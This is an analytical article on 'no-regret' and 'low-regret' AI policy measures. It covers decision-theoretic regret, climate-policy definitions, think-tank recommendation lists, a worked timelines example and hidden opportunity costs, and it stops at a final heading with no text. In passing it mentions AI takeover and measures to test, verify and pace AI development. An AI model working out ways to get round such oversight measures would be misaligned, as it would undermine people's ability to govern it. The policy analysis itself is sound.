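# Critiques of the No-Regret Framing in AI Strategy

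## What does "no-regret" mean?

Writers on AI policy call a measure "no-regret" if they consider it worth taking however artificial intelligence develops. Some researchers expect very powerful AI within a few years (short timelines), while others expect it only after a decade or more (long timelines). They also disagree about how dangerous it would be. A measure that made sense under all these forecasts would let a government act without first deciding which one to believe. Critics argue that no such measures exist, that looking for them makes policy timid, or that politicians can use the label as an excuse. The label has at least four meanings, and the strength of these criticisms depends on which one is meant.

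RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term in a typical way in *Planning and Preparedness*, a short page about its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Researchers at the center ask which "no regret" investments could benefit societies today, whether or not a new risk appears. Suppose a ministry answers, "A public laboratory that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities is a no-regret investment."

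On the *strict reading*, the ministry means that no available alternative would have been better in any scenario it has considered. This is a strong claim, because one better use of the money in one scenario would refute it. On the *status-quo reading*, the ministry means only that having the laboratory is better than doing nothing in every scenario, which it can say without having looked at any other project. On the *co-benefit reading*, the laboratory is worth its cost even if the risk it addresses never appears, perhaps because its staff also find ordinary security flaws and help public bodies buy reliable software. On the *consensus reading*, the ministry means that all the main parties to the debate accept the laboratory, including both those who fear a catastrophe and those who think the fear is overblown. Because this last claim is about the parties' opinions, it could be true of a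 measure that does very little.

RAND's wording is closest to the co-benefit reading, because it describes benefits that arrive with or without the risk and does not compare one investment with another.

These readings overlap but are not equivalent. The difference between the co-benefit and status-quo readings is the easiest to miss. For example, public subsidies for power stations that supply AI data centres might pay for themselves in cheaper electricity if dangerous AI never arrives, which satisfies the co-benefit reading. But someone who thinks faster AI progress raises the danger will say the subsidies fail the status-quo reading, because they are worse than doing nothing if the danger is real. The consensus reading is even more loosely related to the others, since companies may oppose a measure with excellent results because they would bear its cost, and everyone may accept a weak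 one because it threatens nobody.

The strict and status-quo readings differ in their *comparator*, the option against which a measure is judged to be no-regret. The comparator is doing nothing in the status-quo reading and the best alternative in the strict reading. The technical sense of "regret" comes from decision theory, which also uses the best alternative.

### Regret in decision theory

Decision theorists describe a choice under uncertainty by listing the actions open to the decision maker and the scenarios that might turn out to be true, which they call states of nature. Each pairing of an action with a scenario has a payoff, a number for how good the result would be. The regret of action *a* in scenario *s* is then the best payoff available in *s* minus the payoff of *a* in *s*:

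regret(*a*, *s*) = max over all available actions *b* of payoff(*b*, *s*) − payoff(*a*, *s*)

If *a* was the best choice in that scenario, its regret is zero. Otherwise its regret is positive and measures how far *a* fell short of the best choice. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) recounts that the statistician Leonard Savage built a decision rule on this quantity in 1951, in a review of a book by his colleague Abraham Wald.

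In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) calls the quantity "loss" and complains that "regret" is charged with emotion and suggests that the person must eventually find out about the mistake. The complaint applies to the policy label too. A ministry can incur a large regret in the technical sense without anyone learning what the money would have achieved elsewhere, and so without anyone feeling sorry.

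His simplest example is an even-money bet of one unit on some event. A person who takes the bet gains one unit if the event happens and loses one if it does not. Refusing the bet neither gains nor loses money, but it has a regret of one unit if the event happens, because betting would have won that unit. The framework treats doing nothing as an action like any other, so it can be the action with regret.

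Under the strict reading, a no-regret measure has zero regret in every scenario. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains why hard decisions rarely offer such a measure. Suppose action A is better in one scenario and action B is better in another. Neither has zero regret in both, and a planner who does not know which scenario is true cannot know which action is best. An action has zero regret throughout only if it is best, or tied for best, in every scenario, in which case the uncertainty makes no difference to the decision. Manski reports that theorists agree a planner should discard any action if another does at least as well in every scenario and better in some. A planner can defend a choice among the remaining actions as reasonable but cannot show that it is optimal.

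*Minimax regret*, the rule Savage proposed, is one way of choosing among the remaining actions. For each action, the planner finds the scenario in which it falls furthest short of the best available action, then picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. The rule appeals to public bodies that have no agreed way of assigning probabilities, because it doesn't use them, as Anderson and Zachary (2022) observe of infrastructure planning in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*.

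Minimax regret is easy to confuse with *maximin*, which picks the action with the least bad worst outcome. Anderson and Zachary illustrate the difference with a disaster scenario in which every option does badly. A planner who uses maximin will decide based on that scenario alone, even if the options hardly differ in it. Regret in that scenario is close to zero for every option, so a planner who uses minimax regret gives weight to the scenarios where the choice matters.

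A policy chosen by minimax regret can still lead to substantial regret. *Climate policy decisions under uncertainty* (Clarke, 2015) considers a world that can spend C on cutting emissions to avoid climate damage of L. If the damage is coming and the cuts would work, failing to act has a regret of L − C, the damage suffered less the money saved. If the damage is not coming, or the cuts would fail, acting has a regret of C, the money wasted. Minimax regret therefore favours acting when L is more than twice C. (Under the worst-outcome rule, the world would never act if there were any chance of failure, because the worst outcome is paying for cuts that fail.) But a world that acts because minimax regret favours it can still waste all of C. Similarly, someone who defends an AI measure by minimax regret is arguing that its largest possible regret is smaller than that of the alternatives, and the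 measure may still be a mistake.

Every such calculation also depends on what the planner puts on the two lists. Anderson and Zachary show that adding an option can change which of the old options minimises the largest regret, even if nobody would choose the new one, because the new option may set a higher standard in some scenario. They warn that a firm could exploit this where firms submit rival projects. They also show that a planner might measure each option against the average or the median of the alternatives instead of the best.

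Whether a measure counts as "no-regret" also depends on which options are considered. If the ministry's list contains only the testing laboratory and inaction, the strict reading is almost the same as the status-quo reading, and the laboratory passes easily. The choice of scenarios matters as much. Clarke concedes that even a method without probabilities rests on a prior judgement about which scenarios are plausible enough to include, and people who disagree about AI disagree about which ones are.

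### The definition in climate policy

Climate policy has a formal definition that differs from the one in decision theory. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave it in the glossary of its 2001 *Working Group III* report on cutting emissions, which describes a no-regrets policy as one with "net social benefits whether or not there is climate change". The other benefits of such measures, such as lower energy bills and less local air pollution, equal or exceed their cost to society even when avoided climate damage is not counted. The IPCC had used the same definition in its previous assessment. NAB, the climate advisory board of Vanuatu, uses nearly identical wording and adds that these are "measures worth doing anyway".

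This is the co-benefit reading, which does not compare a policy with its alternatives. A home insulation programme qualifies if it saves slightly more in fuel than it costs, even if the same money would have saved ten times as much in factories.

The IPCC noticed this omission. *No Regrets Options*, a section of the same 2001 report, mentions a broader definition, under which a no-regrets policy must also avoid shutting off still better outcomes, for instance by locking a country into one technology. It adds that the literature on cutting emissions had not adopted this definition. Even the broader definition is weaker than the strict reading, because it rules out blocking a better outcome but does not require the measure to be the best use of the money.

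Economists disputed whether many such measures exist. If an economy already uses its resources efficiently, cutting emissions must reduce output, and people are already taking every measure that is worth taking for other reasons. If the economy wastes resources, some cuts can pay for themselves. The IPCC concludes that anyone who believes in a stock of no-regrets options must also believe that markets or institutions are failing, for example through missing information or badly designed taxes, and that policies can correct these failures for less than the benefit gained. It adds that most costing studies had left out some of the side effects and the cost of implementing the policy, which makes their counts of cost-free measures hard to trust.

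Applied to AI, the definition would require the testing laboratory's ordinary uses to justify its cost, without counting the catastrophe it might avert. This test is strict because it excludes the benefit for which most advocates want the laboratory, but it is also lax because the laboratory can pass while a better project goes unfunded. The economists' question applies here too. If the ordinary uses alone justify the cost, someone should be able to explain why companies and governments haven't already paid for them.

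### Low-regret and robust

Some writers use the weaker term *low-regret*, as in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. A low-regret measure may prove a mistake in some scenario, which the strict reading of "no-regret" rules out, but only a small one. The argument then shifts to how large the mistake could be.

The size of the regret depends on what a measure is compared with. If a laboratory turns out to be harmless but useless, its regret compared with doing nothing is at most what it cost. Compared with the best alternative, the regret includes whatever the same money and people would have achieved elsewhere. Even a laboratory with a small budget could therefore have a large regret if it employed the few specialists whom another agency needed to protect AI companies from theft. Minimax regret selects the option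 with the smallest maximum regret, but that regret may still be large.

A *robust* measure gives acceptable results in every scenario considered, but it may be the best choice in none of them, so choosing it can involve some regret in every scenario. A pocket umbrella is robust, for example, even though a large umbrella is better in heavy rain and no umbrella is better in sunshine. Manski writes of actions that work "uniformly well" over all possible states, and treats maximin and minimax regret as two ways of making that phrase precise.

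In AI policy, arguments for robustness often appear alongside arguments from *option value*, the benefit of keeping a future choice open. Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, proposes a strategy he and Christoph Winter call "radical optionality". Governments would avoid over-regulating in the short term while building the institutional capacity to regulate far more advanced systems if those arrive, so that they could respond to a wide range of developments, including ones nobody foresaw. The strategy may well be robust, but governments could still regret it. They might spend money on capacity they never need, or wish they had regulated more if very powerful AI came sooner than expected.

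(In machine learning, "no-regret learning" is a different idea: it refers to algorithms whose average shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight shrinks towards zero over many repeated decisions.)

### What the objections attack

The opportunity-cost objection to the strict reading is that every measure uses money, staff, time or political support that could have done more good elsewhere in some scenario, so no action is free of regret. The timidity objection to the consensus reading is that people who look for measures nobody disputes will miss the contested ones that may matter most. The political-cover objection to the co-benefit reading is that officials can adopt measures that were worth doing anyway and claim to have dealt with a risk they have barely addressed. This objection has a history in US climate politics. The coalition reply is that the consensus reading is useful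 as a working rule, because it helps people with opposed forecasts find measures they can all support and begin to act together.

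## Which AI measures have been called no-regret, and on what grounds?

Five documents from research organisations in the United States and Europe call AI measures no-regret or use a similar description. RAND uses the term "no-regret" and the Institute for Progress uses "low-regret". The other three documents describe their measures as "robust", as having "minimal downside risk" or as imposing "negligible burdens" on AI companies. The documents differ most in what they leave uncertain, which matters because a measure that is safe under one uncertainty can be a mistake under another. RAND's researchers do not assume which strategy the United States will adopt. Other writers do not assume how fast AI will develop or who will control it, and the Institute for Progress does not assume that the risk it wants to prepare for is real.

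### Steps to take before choosing a national strategy

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 lists short- and medium-term steps for preserving American advantages in AI. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a RAND publication, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) think that plans centred on the technology miss part of the problem, because AI may transform business, government, education and the military together. They survey existing AI strategy documents, identify the main difficulties in writing a national strategy, and outline six "archetypal" strategies, which are simplified models of what the country might pursue. They finish with several no-regret steps that could serve as a foundation for a comprehensive strategy.

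Under this design, the steps should be worth taking whichever strategy the government later adopts. Claims in decision theory are different because they concern scenarios the planner cannot control, such as whether AI progress slows down, whereas a government chooses its national strategy. Suppose a government hires AI specialists this year. They can help public bodies buy and adapt systems if it later decides to spread AI through the economy, or test models if it decides to put safety first. Hiring them early has option value compared with waiting until the government has settled on a strategy, because they are useful under either one.

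The claim is closest to the status-quo reading, except that it covers strategies rather than scenarios. It is also close to the consensus reading if each strategy has its own supporters, since none of those supporters would have much reason to object to a step that serves all six strategies. But it offers little protection against a bad forecast, because all six strategies could rest on the same mistaken belief about how AI will develop. Mazarr and Agachi do treat the shape of the transition as uncertain, and they suggest that its effects may arrive later than some enthusiasts claim.

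### Options tested against five futures

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, deals directly with uncertainty about AI's development. CFG's *AI Preparedness* contains twenty policy options that its evaluators expect to perform well in five scenarios:

- *Plateau*: progress slows, and Europe narrows its gap with the leaders.
- *Big AI*: progress continues at its present pace, and a few companies dominate.
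- *Arms Race*: the United States and China compete through AI and treat safety as secondary.
- *Diplomacy*: a serious incident, or credible evidence of catastrophic risk, brings governments to negotiate common rules.
- *Takeoff*: AI systems fully automate the research that improves them, so that each advance speeds up the next.

The set covers both short and long timelines, and it also varies who holds power over the technology.

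CFG began with more than forty possible measures. Its evaluators rated each one for urgency, political tractability, difficulty of implementation and robustness across the scenarios. They also stated how confident they were in recommending it, and each chose a top ten. CFG kept the twenty measures that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and top-ten votes.

CFG's first option is for the European Union to harmonise its financial rules so that investors can fund AI companies across 27 countries without dealing with 27 sets of requirements. CFG rates this as critical in Big AI and Arms Race, where access to capital decides who can compete, essential in Takeoff, where Europe would have to raise money fast, and important in Diplomacy. In Plateau, the reform is still valuable but less urgent. The option is "robust" in the sense that it has some value in all five scenarios,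 which satisfies the status-quo reading, but CFG does not claim that it is the best option in any of them.

CFG did compare options with each other, keeping only those that outperformed roughly half of the longlist. This is closer to the strict reading than simply comparing each option with inaction. However, the ranking is based on experts' ratings and votes, which do not show how much the same money would achieve in different projects. CFG also marked an option as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators saw a significant downside in a particular scenario. CFG describes this mark as a warning that did not automatically remove the option.

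The twenty options fall under three headings. To build capacity, CFG proposes measures such as hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay and creating zones with faster permits for computing facilities. To defend Europe's digital independence, its options include AI-powered cyber defence and a high-security data centre. For global leadership, it proposes more research on AI safety, partnerships with countries such as Japan and Canada, and a "CERN for AI", a jointly governed institution that would train its own models.

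CFG warns governments against picking single items from this portfolio, because it thinks that carrying out only part of the programme may not deliver even part of the results. The CERN for AI, for instance, would depend on the computing zones. Yet CFG also calls the options suggestions whose priority will vary with local politics. The warning makes it harder to call any single option robust. If the options work only together, the question is whether a government might regret adopting and paying for all twenty.

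Political agreement made an option more likely to be listed but was not required. CFG says it favours tractable measures over politically difficult ones, but it gives its own capital-markets reform the lowest rating for tractability and the highest for difficulty.

### Preparing for a risk that may not appear

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind Fist and Khan's article, gives the most explicit selection criteria. It covers automated AI R&D, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" this work through international coordination.

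Fist and colleagues accept only part of the letter's reasoning. They find good evidence that AI companies are automating more of their research, but less evidence that this is speeding up progress. For example, Anthropic's own tests put its recent Mythos models on a steeper trend, while independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Full automation might speed up progress dramatically or only keep the present trend going. They regard the letter's other claims, that automation would be dangerous and that pacing is a good response, as hard to measure.

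Fist and Khan recommend preparing anyway, because the direct harms could be severe and because a government caught unprepared might answer a public scare with a crude measure such as a broad ban on data centres. The "low-regret" label applies only to this preparation, not to pacing itself. They say they are not certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, partly because governments may regulate badly. They favour a conditional version, in which officials would define in advance which automated research is too dangerous. If a company crossed that threshold, officials would give it incentives to move researchers and computing power into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely.

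The Institute for Progress report sets five criteria for preparatory measures. Each measure should:

1. target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI R&D and its risks turn out to be unlikely;
4. avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
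5. avoid creating a new regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

The criterion about cost and benefit does most to justify the label. The IPCC's definition of a no-regrets climate policy requires the other benefits to cover the cost. Here a measure can qualify either by costing little, even if it has no other benefits, or by bringing clear benefits, even if they are smaller than its cost. The first kind of measure is low-regret, and the second would fail the IPCC's test. The executive summary's version is looser and requires only that a measure "have upside" if the risk proves unlikely.

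The other criteria rule out particular harms, such as delaying useful products or penalising careful companies. A measure that avoids these harms is less likely to be worse than doing nothing, so the criteria support the status-quo reading. None of the five criteria requires comparing a measure with another use of the same money.

Fist and colleagues apply the criteria to 23 recommendations in seven areas. They give reasons for each recommendation without scoring it on all five criteria, but the criteria's influence is often visible. On transparency, they list detailed information that companies should publish, including how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI. They want companies to publish most of it voluntarily, and would have Congress legislate only on risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection, and the documents in which companies describe how their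 models should behave. This narrow mandate gives a regulator less power to misuse.

Fist and colleagues make an explicit co-benefit argument for the recommendations on government expertise. They consider these measures worth taking immediately because they would help the government deal with many AI risks even if full automation never arrived. The measures include more money and authority for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, and a clearer division of work between agencies.

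They would also have CAISI write guidelines for a period of very rapid progress. They do not think present conditions justify carrying out the guidelines, and they ask nobody to commit to doing so. They see the main value in the planning itself. The guidelines impose little burden partly because they bind no one, which also means they would reduce the danger only if somebody later chose to use them.

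The co-benefit case is strongest for what the report calls resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from AI-driven disruption. Its recommendations for resilience include using AI to find and repair flaws in widely used software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and keeping reserves of protective equipment for pandemics. Criminals already exploit software flaws and natural pandemics will occur, so these measures could be useful even if AI companies never automated their research.

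Six recommendations concern verification, which would let rival companies or countries check how each other's AI chips are being used without seeing secret data. They include a public-private consortium, prize competitions and a pilot data centre. The Institute for Progress argues that without such technology an international agreement would need intrusive inspections or data centre shutdowns. The tools would have some use outside a pacing agreement, since companies could, for instance, show one another that they had kept dangerous virology data out of training. But that benefit also assumes that AI is dangerous enough to need such safeguards. If AI turned out to be mild, much of the investment would have gone into tools that nobody used, so verification fits the low-regret reading better than the co-benefit one.

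A footnote in this part of the report considers whether the same money could be better spent elsewhere, a comparison the criteria leave out. It suggests that the National Science Foundation should not spend its limited money on verification if philanthropists fill the funding gap there.

The hardest test of the criteria is the area with the most recommendations, which has seven measures to extend the American lead over China. These include tightening export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) from theft, increasing the electricity supply and making data centres easier to build. Fist and colleagues put the lead at about eight months and think policy could extend it to more than two years in the best case. American companies could then move computing power from automated research to safety without falling behind.

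Cheaper power or a stronger industry may still be useful if the risk never appears. If the risk is real, the result depends on how companies use their extra time. Companies that use it to speed up automation could leave the world worse off than if the government had done nothing. The status-quo reading therefore holds for these measures only if companies, or officials with influence over them, choose caution.

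The last two recommendations are diplomatic. The United States would use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint risk guidelines and prepare verification, and national AI institutes in other countries would work on the same problems. Fist and colleagues justify both by arguing that they create option value, since discussing an agreement does not oblige anyone to sign one.

In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) called the list's ideas actionable and wrote that they would give countries, especially the United States, more moves to make. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies whose research the list covers. His praise is for the ideas' option value. It gives little indication of whether sceptics would accept the list, because he had already indicated that he would support managing the pace of AI development.

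### Measures that cost AI companies little

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock defend their proposed policies by saying they expect negligible effects on AI companies and innovation, with the costs falling on taxpayers. Governments would protect whistleblowers, exchange information with allies, write legal definitions that officials can update quickly, and require companies to report information about advanced models. They would also publish voluntary standards for protecting model weights and build the capacity to test models before release.

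Winter and Bullock compare this programme with two alternatives. They think that leaving safety to the market would fail because competition pushes companies to move fast and invest too little in preventing harm to others. They also think that strict precautionary regulation could drive development abroad, and that officials would have little idea what to regulate while the risks remain unclear. Including strict regulation makes this a harder test than a comparison with doing nothing, because many people who worry about AI would choose strict regulation over this programme.

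They argue that if AI may transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, almost anything that slightly improves the odds of a good outcome justifies its cost. If a good outcome is worth a trillion dollars more than a bad one, a measure that raises its probability by one in ten thousand is worth $100 million. This calculation supports spending the money over doing nothing, but it also supports every other measure with a similar effect, so a government cannot use it to decide which to fund first. It also counts the reduction in risk, which the co-benefit reading leaves out.

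Winter and Bullock say that optimists and pessimists about AI should agree on building this capacity even if they disagree about how to use it. That is a version of the consensus reading, though it is a claim about what people ought to accept and does not show that they do. It also rests on five assumptions:

- There is a real possibility of transformative AI within roughly ten years.
- Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance.
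- Nobody knows with much confidence how it will develop or how best to govern it.
- It will eventually need some governance.
- Building the institutions takes so long that governments cannot safely wait for the uncertainty to clear.

Someone who thinks transformative AI is many decades away can reject the assumption about timing, and someone who expects a catastrophe can reject the one about benefits. The agreement is therefore among people in the middle of the debate. Whether "negligible" is accurate also depends on how governments carry out the policies. Some of the proposed testing is mandatory, and a mandatory test could delay a product if the testers were slow or found a problem.

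*Beyond Corporate Promises*, a blog post from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends "relatively light-touch, low-cost measures" that the US government could take while comprehensive regulation remains years away. It compares these measures with waiting for that regulation, but does not test them against different futures. It assumes that AI capabilities will keep advancing quickly, so it does not show how the measures would fare if progress stopped.

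CSET's recommendations build on what companies already do voluntarily, including the safety commitments that leading developers made in Seoul in 2024. Security agencies would share intelligence about hackers with AI companies, and national laboratories would continue to use classified data to test models for chemical and biological dangers. CAISI would bring experts together to agree on best practices for managing risk. CSET notes that this process would also inform any future law, for example by showing that a proposed safety standard is unworkable. The government would therefore learn something useful even if companies ignored the advice.

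These grounds fit the low-regret reading, and CSET adds that agencies could carry out many of the measures with powers and resources they already have. But it also says that legislation may be necessary if companies do not disclose enough voluntarily, and that protecting model weights from foreign governments could take years. On transparency, CSET warns that publishing a model's dangerous capabilities could leave officials too little time to respond, while keeping them secret could breed mistrust between countries. A recommendation to be more transparent therefore has a small downside only if officials handle that choice well.

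### What the lists share

Fist and colleagues, Winter and Bullock, and CSET all recommend whistleblower protection and greater transparency. All three, and CFG, also want more technical expertise in government and better security for advanced models. This overlap may show that the measures make sense from several starting points, but it is weaker evidence than four independent judgements would be, because the organisations draw on one another's work. For example, Fist and colleagues base their account of what companies should disclose partly on CSET's work, and they use RAND's guidelines on data centre security.

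The lists also serve different governments. Fist and colleagues want to extend the American lead, while CFG wants Europe to depend less on foreign technology. Both recommend verification, but CFG hopes to make Europe a trusted broker between rivals, whereas Fist and colleagues want the US government involved from the start. They concede that this could reduce other governments' confidence in the technology, but they think speed matters more. Brussels could regret a decision that Washington would not, so a no-regret claim is incomplete unless it specifies whose gains and losses count.

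The table lists the grounds on which each group defends its measures, and the reading that fits those grounds best.

| Source | Measures | What remains uncertain | Comparator | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazarr and Agachi | First steps towards a US national strategy | Which strategy the country will choose | Waiting for a settled strategy | Status-quo, across six strategies |
| CFG | 20 options for Europe | How AI develops and who controls it | Inaction, plus expert ranking against other options | Status-quo, across five scenarios |
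| Fist and colleagues | 23 US measures in seven areas | Whether automated AI R&D and its risks appear | Mainly doing nothing | Co-benefit for some measures, low-regret for others |
| Winter and Bullock | Reporting, testing and flexible regulatory powers | When transformative AI arrives and how to govern it | Market-led development and precautionary regulation | Consensus, among people who accept five assumptions |
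| CSET | Intelligence sharing, transparency and best practices | No range of scenarios; assumes rapid progress | Waiting for comprehensive regulation | Low-regret |

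## Is any action free of regret once opportunity costs are counted?

Under the strict reading, a no-regret action must be the best one available in every scenario, and measures that compete for the same resources rarely are. If a government has only one team, and the team's best use is emergency planning when powerful AI arrives soon but institution-building when it arrives late, the government will regret either choice in one of the two scenarios.

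In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage describes a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and believes that the next presidential election matters to the decision. He realizes that he would buy if the Democrat won and also if the Republican won, so he buys without waiting for the result. Savage adds that people can all too seldom settle a decision this way. Even this case is easy, because the businessman is only comparing buying with not buying. If he could afford only one of five properties, the same property would have to be the best purchase under both presidents for this reasoning to settle his choice.

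In AI policy, the scarce resources include money, skilled staff, legislative time and political goodwill. Money that pays for a testing laboratory can't also pay for stronger security, and a specialist who can test frontier models can work for only one employer at a time. A legislature has time for few technology bills in a session, so a modest transparency law may take the place of a stronger one. A government that relies on the goodwill of companies, allies and voters for one demand may have less of it for the next. Measures that draw on different resources may not compete at all. A stockpile of protective equipment takes money and warehouse space, while a whistleblower law mostly takes legislative time.

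### A worked example

Suppose a government has one small team of specialists that it cannot divide. The team can build the capacity to evaluate AI models (A), prepare emergency measures for the arrival of very powerful AI (B), slowly build institutions (C), or do nothing. In the invented payoffs below, B does harm under long timelines because the emergency measures would restrict useful AI for years before any danger justified them.

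| Action | Payoff, short timelines | Payoff, long timelines | Regret, short | Regret, long | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: evaluation capacity | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| B: emergency measures | 10 | −2 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| C: slow institution-building | 0 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

Under short timelines, the best payoff is B's 10, so A's regret is 10 − 4 = 6. Under long timelines, the best payoff is C's 9, so A's regret is 9 − 4 = 5. A therefore fails the strict reading in both scenarios. It passes the status-quo reading because its payoff is 4 higher than doing nothing in both. A is also the minimax-regret choice because its largest regret, 6, is lower than any other option's largest regret.

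A looks worse to anyone who has a forecast. Let *p* be the probability of short timelines. The expected value of an action is the average of its payoffs, weighted by their probabilities:

- A: 4
- B: 10*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 2
- C: 9(1 − *p*) = 9 − 9*p*

B has a higher expected value than A if *p* is above 0.5, and C does if *p* is below about 0.56. Every possible value of *p* meets at least one of these conditions, so A never has the highest expected value, even though it does some good under every forecast. For example, someone who thinks the two scenarios are equally likely expects 4 from A and 4.5 from C.

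The case against A is stronger if the government can divide its effort and each share brings a proportional return. Putting 43% into B and 57% into C would yield 43% of 10, or about 4.3, under short timelines, and 57% of 9 minus 43% of 2, also about 4.3, under long timelines. This mixture is better than A in both scenarios, so a planner can discard A without knowing how likely either scenario is. Minimax regret no longer selects A either, because a split of 48% to B and 52% to C has a largest regret of about 5.3, which is lower than A's.

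Proportional returns are a strong assumption. Half an emergency plan may be worth nothing, in which case the government does have to choose. But the first half of the effort may bring more than half of the benefit, which would make splitting even more attractive.

If evaluation capacity is worth 5 in each scenario instead of 4, B is better than A only if *p* is above about 0.58, and C only if *p* is below about 0.44. Between those values, A is the best choice. The mixture of B and C still yields 4.3, so it no longer beats A in both scenarios. A still has regret in each scenario and fails the strict reading, but someone who is unsure about timelines now has a good reason to choose it.

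When the payoff is below about 4.3, A is never the best choice. Above that, A is best for some range of forecasts. The objection shows that A has an opportunity cost that the "no-regret" label hides, but not whether that cost is large enough to reject A.

### How much AI payoffs depend on timelines

The example depends on some work being useful only if AI arrives soon and other work only if it arrives late. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives real cases of both. Its *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI systems fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. "Leverage" here means how much good a strategy would do if a scenario came true.

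Detailed plans for reducing risk with techniques that are ready to use are most valuable if automation comes by 2027. Strategies that take years to produce results are worth more if automation comes later. These include outreach to high-school and college students, support for candidates seeking junior political office, and growing an AI safety community in China.

The scarce resource also changes with the timeline. If automation comes by 2027, Forethought expects a shortage of talented people rather than money, because new projects could not hire and train staff fast enough to use tens of billions of dollars well. With more time, funders can scale up gradually. Forethought therefore suggests that experienced researchers and policymakers trying to prevent an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, focus on short timelines. It suggests that funders with the same aim focus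 on scenarios closer to 2035. A project's opportunity cost can therefore be higher for its staff than for its funders.

Forethought's estimates of leverage show how uncertain the magnitudes are. Assuming no takeover, one contributor estimated that the future would be 29% better if automation came in 2035 instead of 2027, and another estimated 54%. Leaving aside how likely each date is, these figures imply that someone working to prevent a takeover should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk by that much more in that scenario. But the contributors describe several of their inputs as guesses, and Forethought says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have reversed the ranking. In the worked example, a 7% change in A's payoff is enough to alter the conclusion, and nobody can yet estimate the payoffs of AI policy that precisely.

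Forethought does not criticise the no-regret label, and it accepts that many strategies help under a range of timelines. Its most useful point for the objection is that people cannot always put off long-timeline work without losing something, and that it is often useful to start some of it now. A student who first hears about AI safety this year could be an experienced researcher by 2035, which would not be possible if they first heard about it in 2033. Preparing for short timelines first, and turning to the slow work later if AI has not arrived, therefore may not avoid the competition between B and C.

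The case for A also depends on how much delay reduces C's value. Suppose the government will receive a second unit of effort later if timelines turn out to be long. If C could wait for that unit without losing any value, the government would only have to choose between A and B now, and A would be the better choice whenever short timelines had a probability below one half. The more value C loses by waiting, the stronger the case for spending the first unit on C. Defenders of a moderate measure like A therefore cannot simply assume that the slower work can start later.

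### "Costless" measures in climate policy

Some costs are hard to estimate because they never appear in a budget. Climate economists have studied this problem with far more data than AI researchers have. In *Science*, Kotchen, Rising and Wagner (2023) asked why two standard methods of estimating the cost of cutting greenhouse gas emissions produce such different results.

The bottom-up approach assesses one activity at a time, comparing its lifetime cost with that of a reference technology. If an electric car costs less than a comparable conventional car once maintenance and running costs are included, the emissions it avoids have a negative cost. The IPCC used this approach in its 2022 report, drawing on 175 sources for 43 activities, such as installing renewable energy and making buildings more efficient. The consultancy McKinsey used a similar method in 2009.

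The top-down approach models the whole economy. Kotchen and colleagues used three such models, DICE, FUND and PAGE, which the US government has traditionally relied on to estimate climate damage. These models include opportunity costs, since money spent on cutting emissions can't go to other investments that promote growth. They also assume that every cut costs something, on the grounds that people would already have made any cut that paid for itself.

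The IPCC estimates that the world could reduce its 2030 emissions by 43% at costs of up to $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while the average of the three models is 26%. The IPCC and McKinsey both include cuts of about 16% that would save money, while the models include none. When Kotchen and colleagues removed these seemingly free cuts, the two approaches differed by less than 2 percentage points at costs between $20 and $50, so nearly all of the disagreement was about whether free measures exist.

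The models contain no free measures because their designers assumed there were none, so this does not show that such measures don't exist. But the bottom-up figures are also incomplete, because the IPCC acknowledges barriers to adoption but leaves them out of its cost estimates. Some drivers, for example, prefer a conventional car for its performance or because they are used to it. Others lack information, cannot pay the higher upfront price of an electric car, or live where there are no charging stations. Kotchen and colleagues report that studies of particular programmes often find higher costs than engineers predicted, whereas studies of broad environmental policies often find lower costs than economists predicted. They suggest that bottom-up estimates are often too low and top-down estimates often too high, with the true costs somewhere in between.

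One of the three economists, Wagner (2024), later partly defended the bottom-up estimates in *What counts as climate mitigation costs*. He agrees that the barriers are real, but thinks climate and energy policies should overcome them. On this view, a list of cheap measures is useful as a call for action and as a guide to those barriers. He also warns that saying something should happen does not make it happen.

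The reply works better for some barriers than for others. A government can remove a shortage of charging stations, though the money to build them could have gone elsewhere. A driver who prefers a familiar car loses something by switching, and that preference may remain after the stations open.

Kotchen and colleagues write only about emissions, so any lesson for AI is an analogy. A government that wants to hire AI specialists may face slow recruitment rules and low pay scales, which are barriers in Wagner's sense, and it can change both. It cannot quickly increase the number of specialists in the world, so each one it hires leaves another employer, which is an opportunity cost. A budget that lists only salaries would omit both the barriers and the opportunity cost.

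### "No regrets" measures that made people more vulnerable

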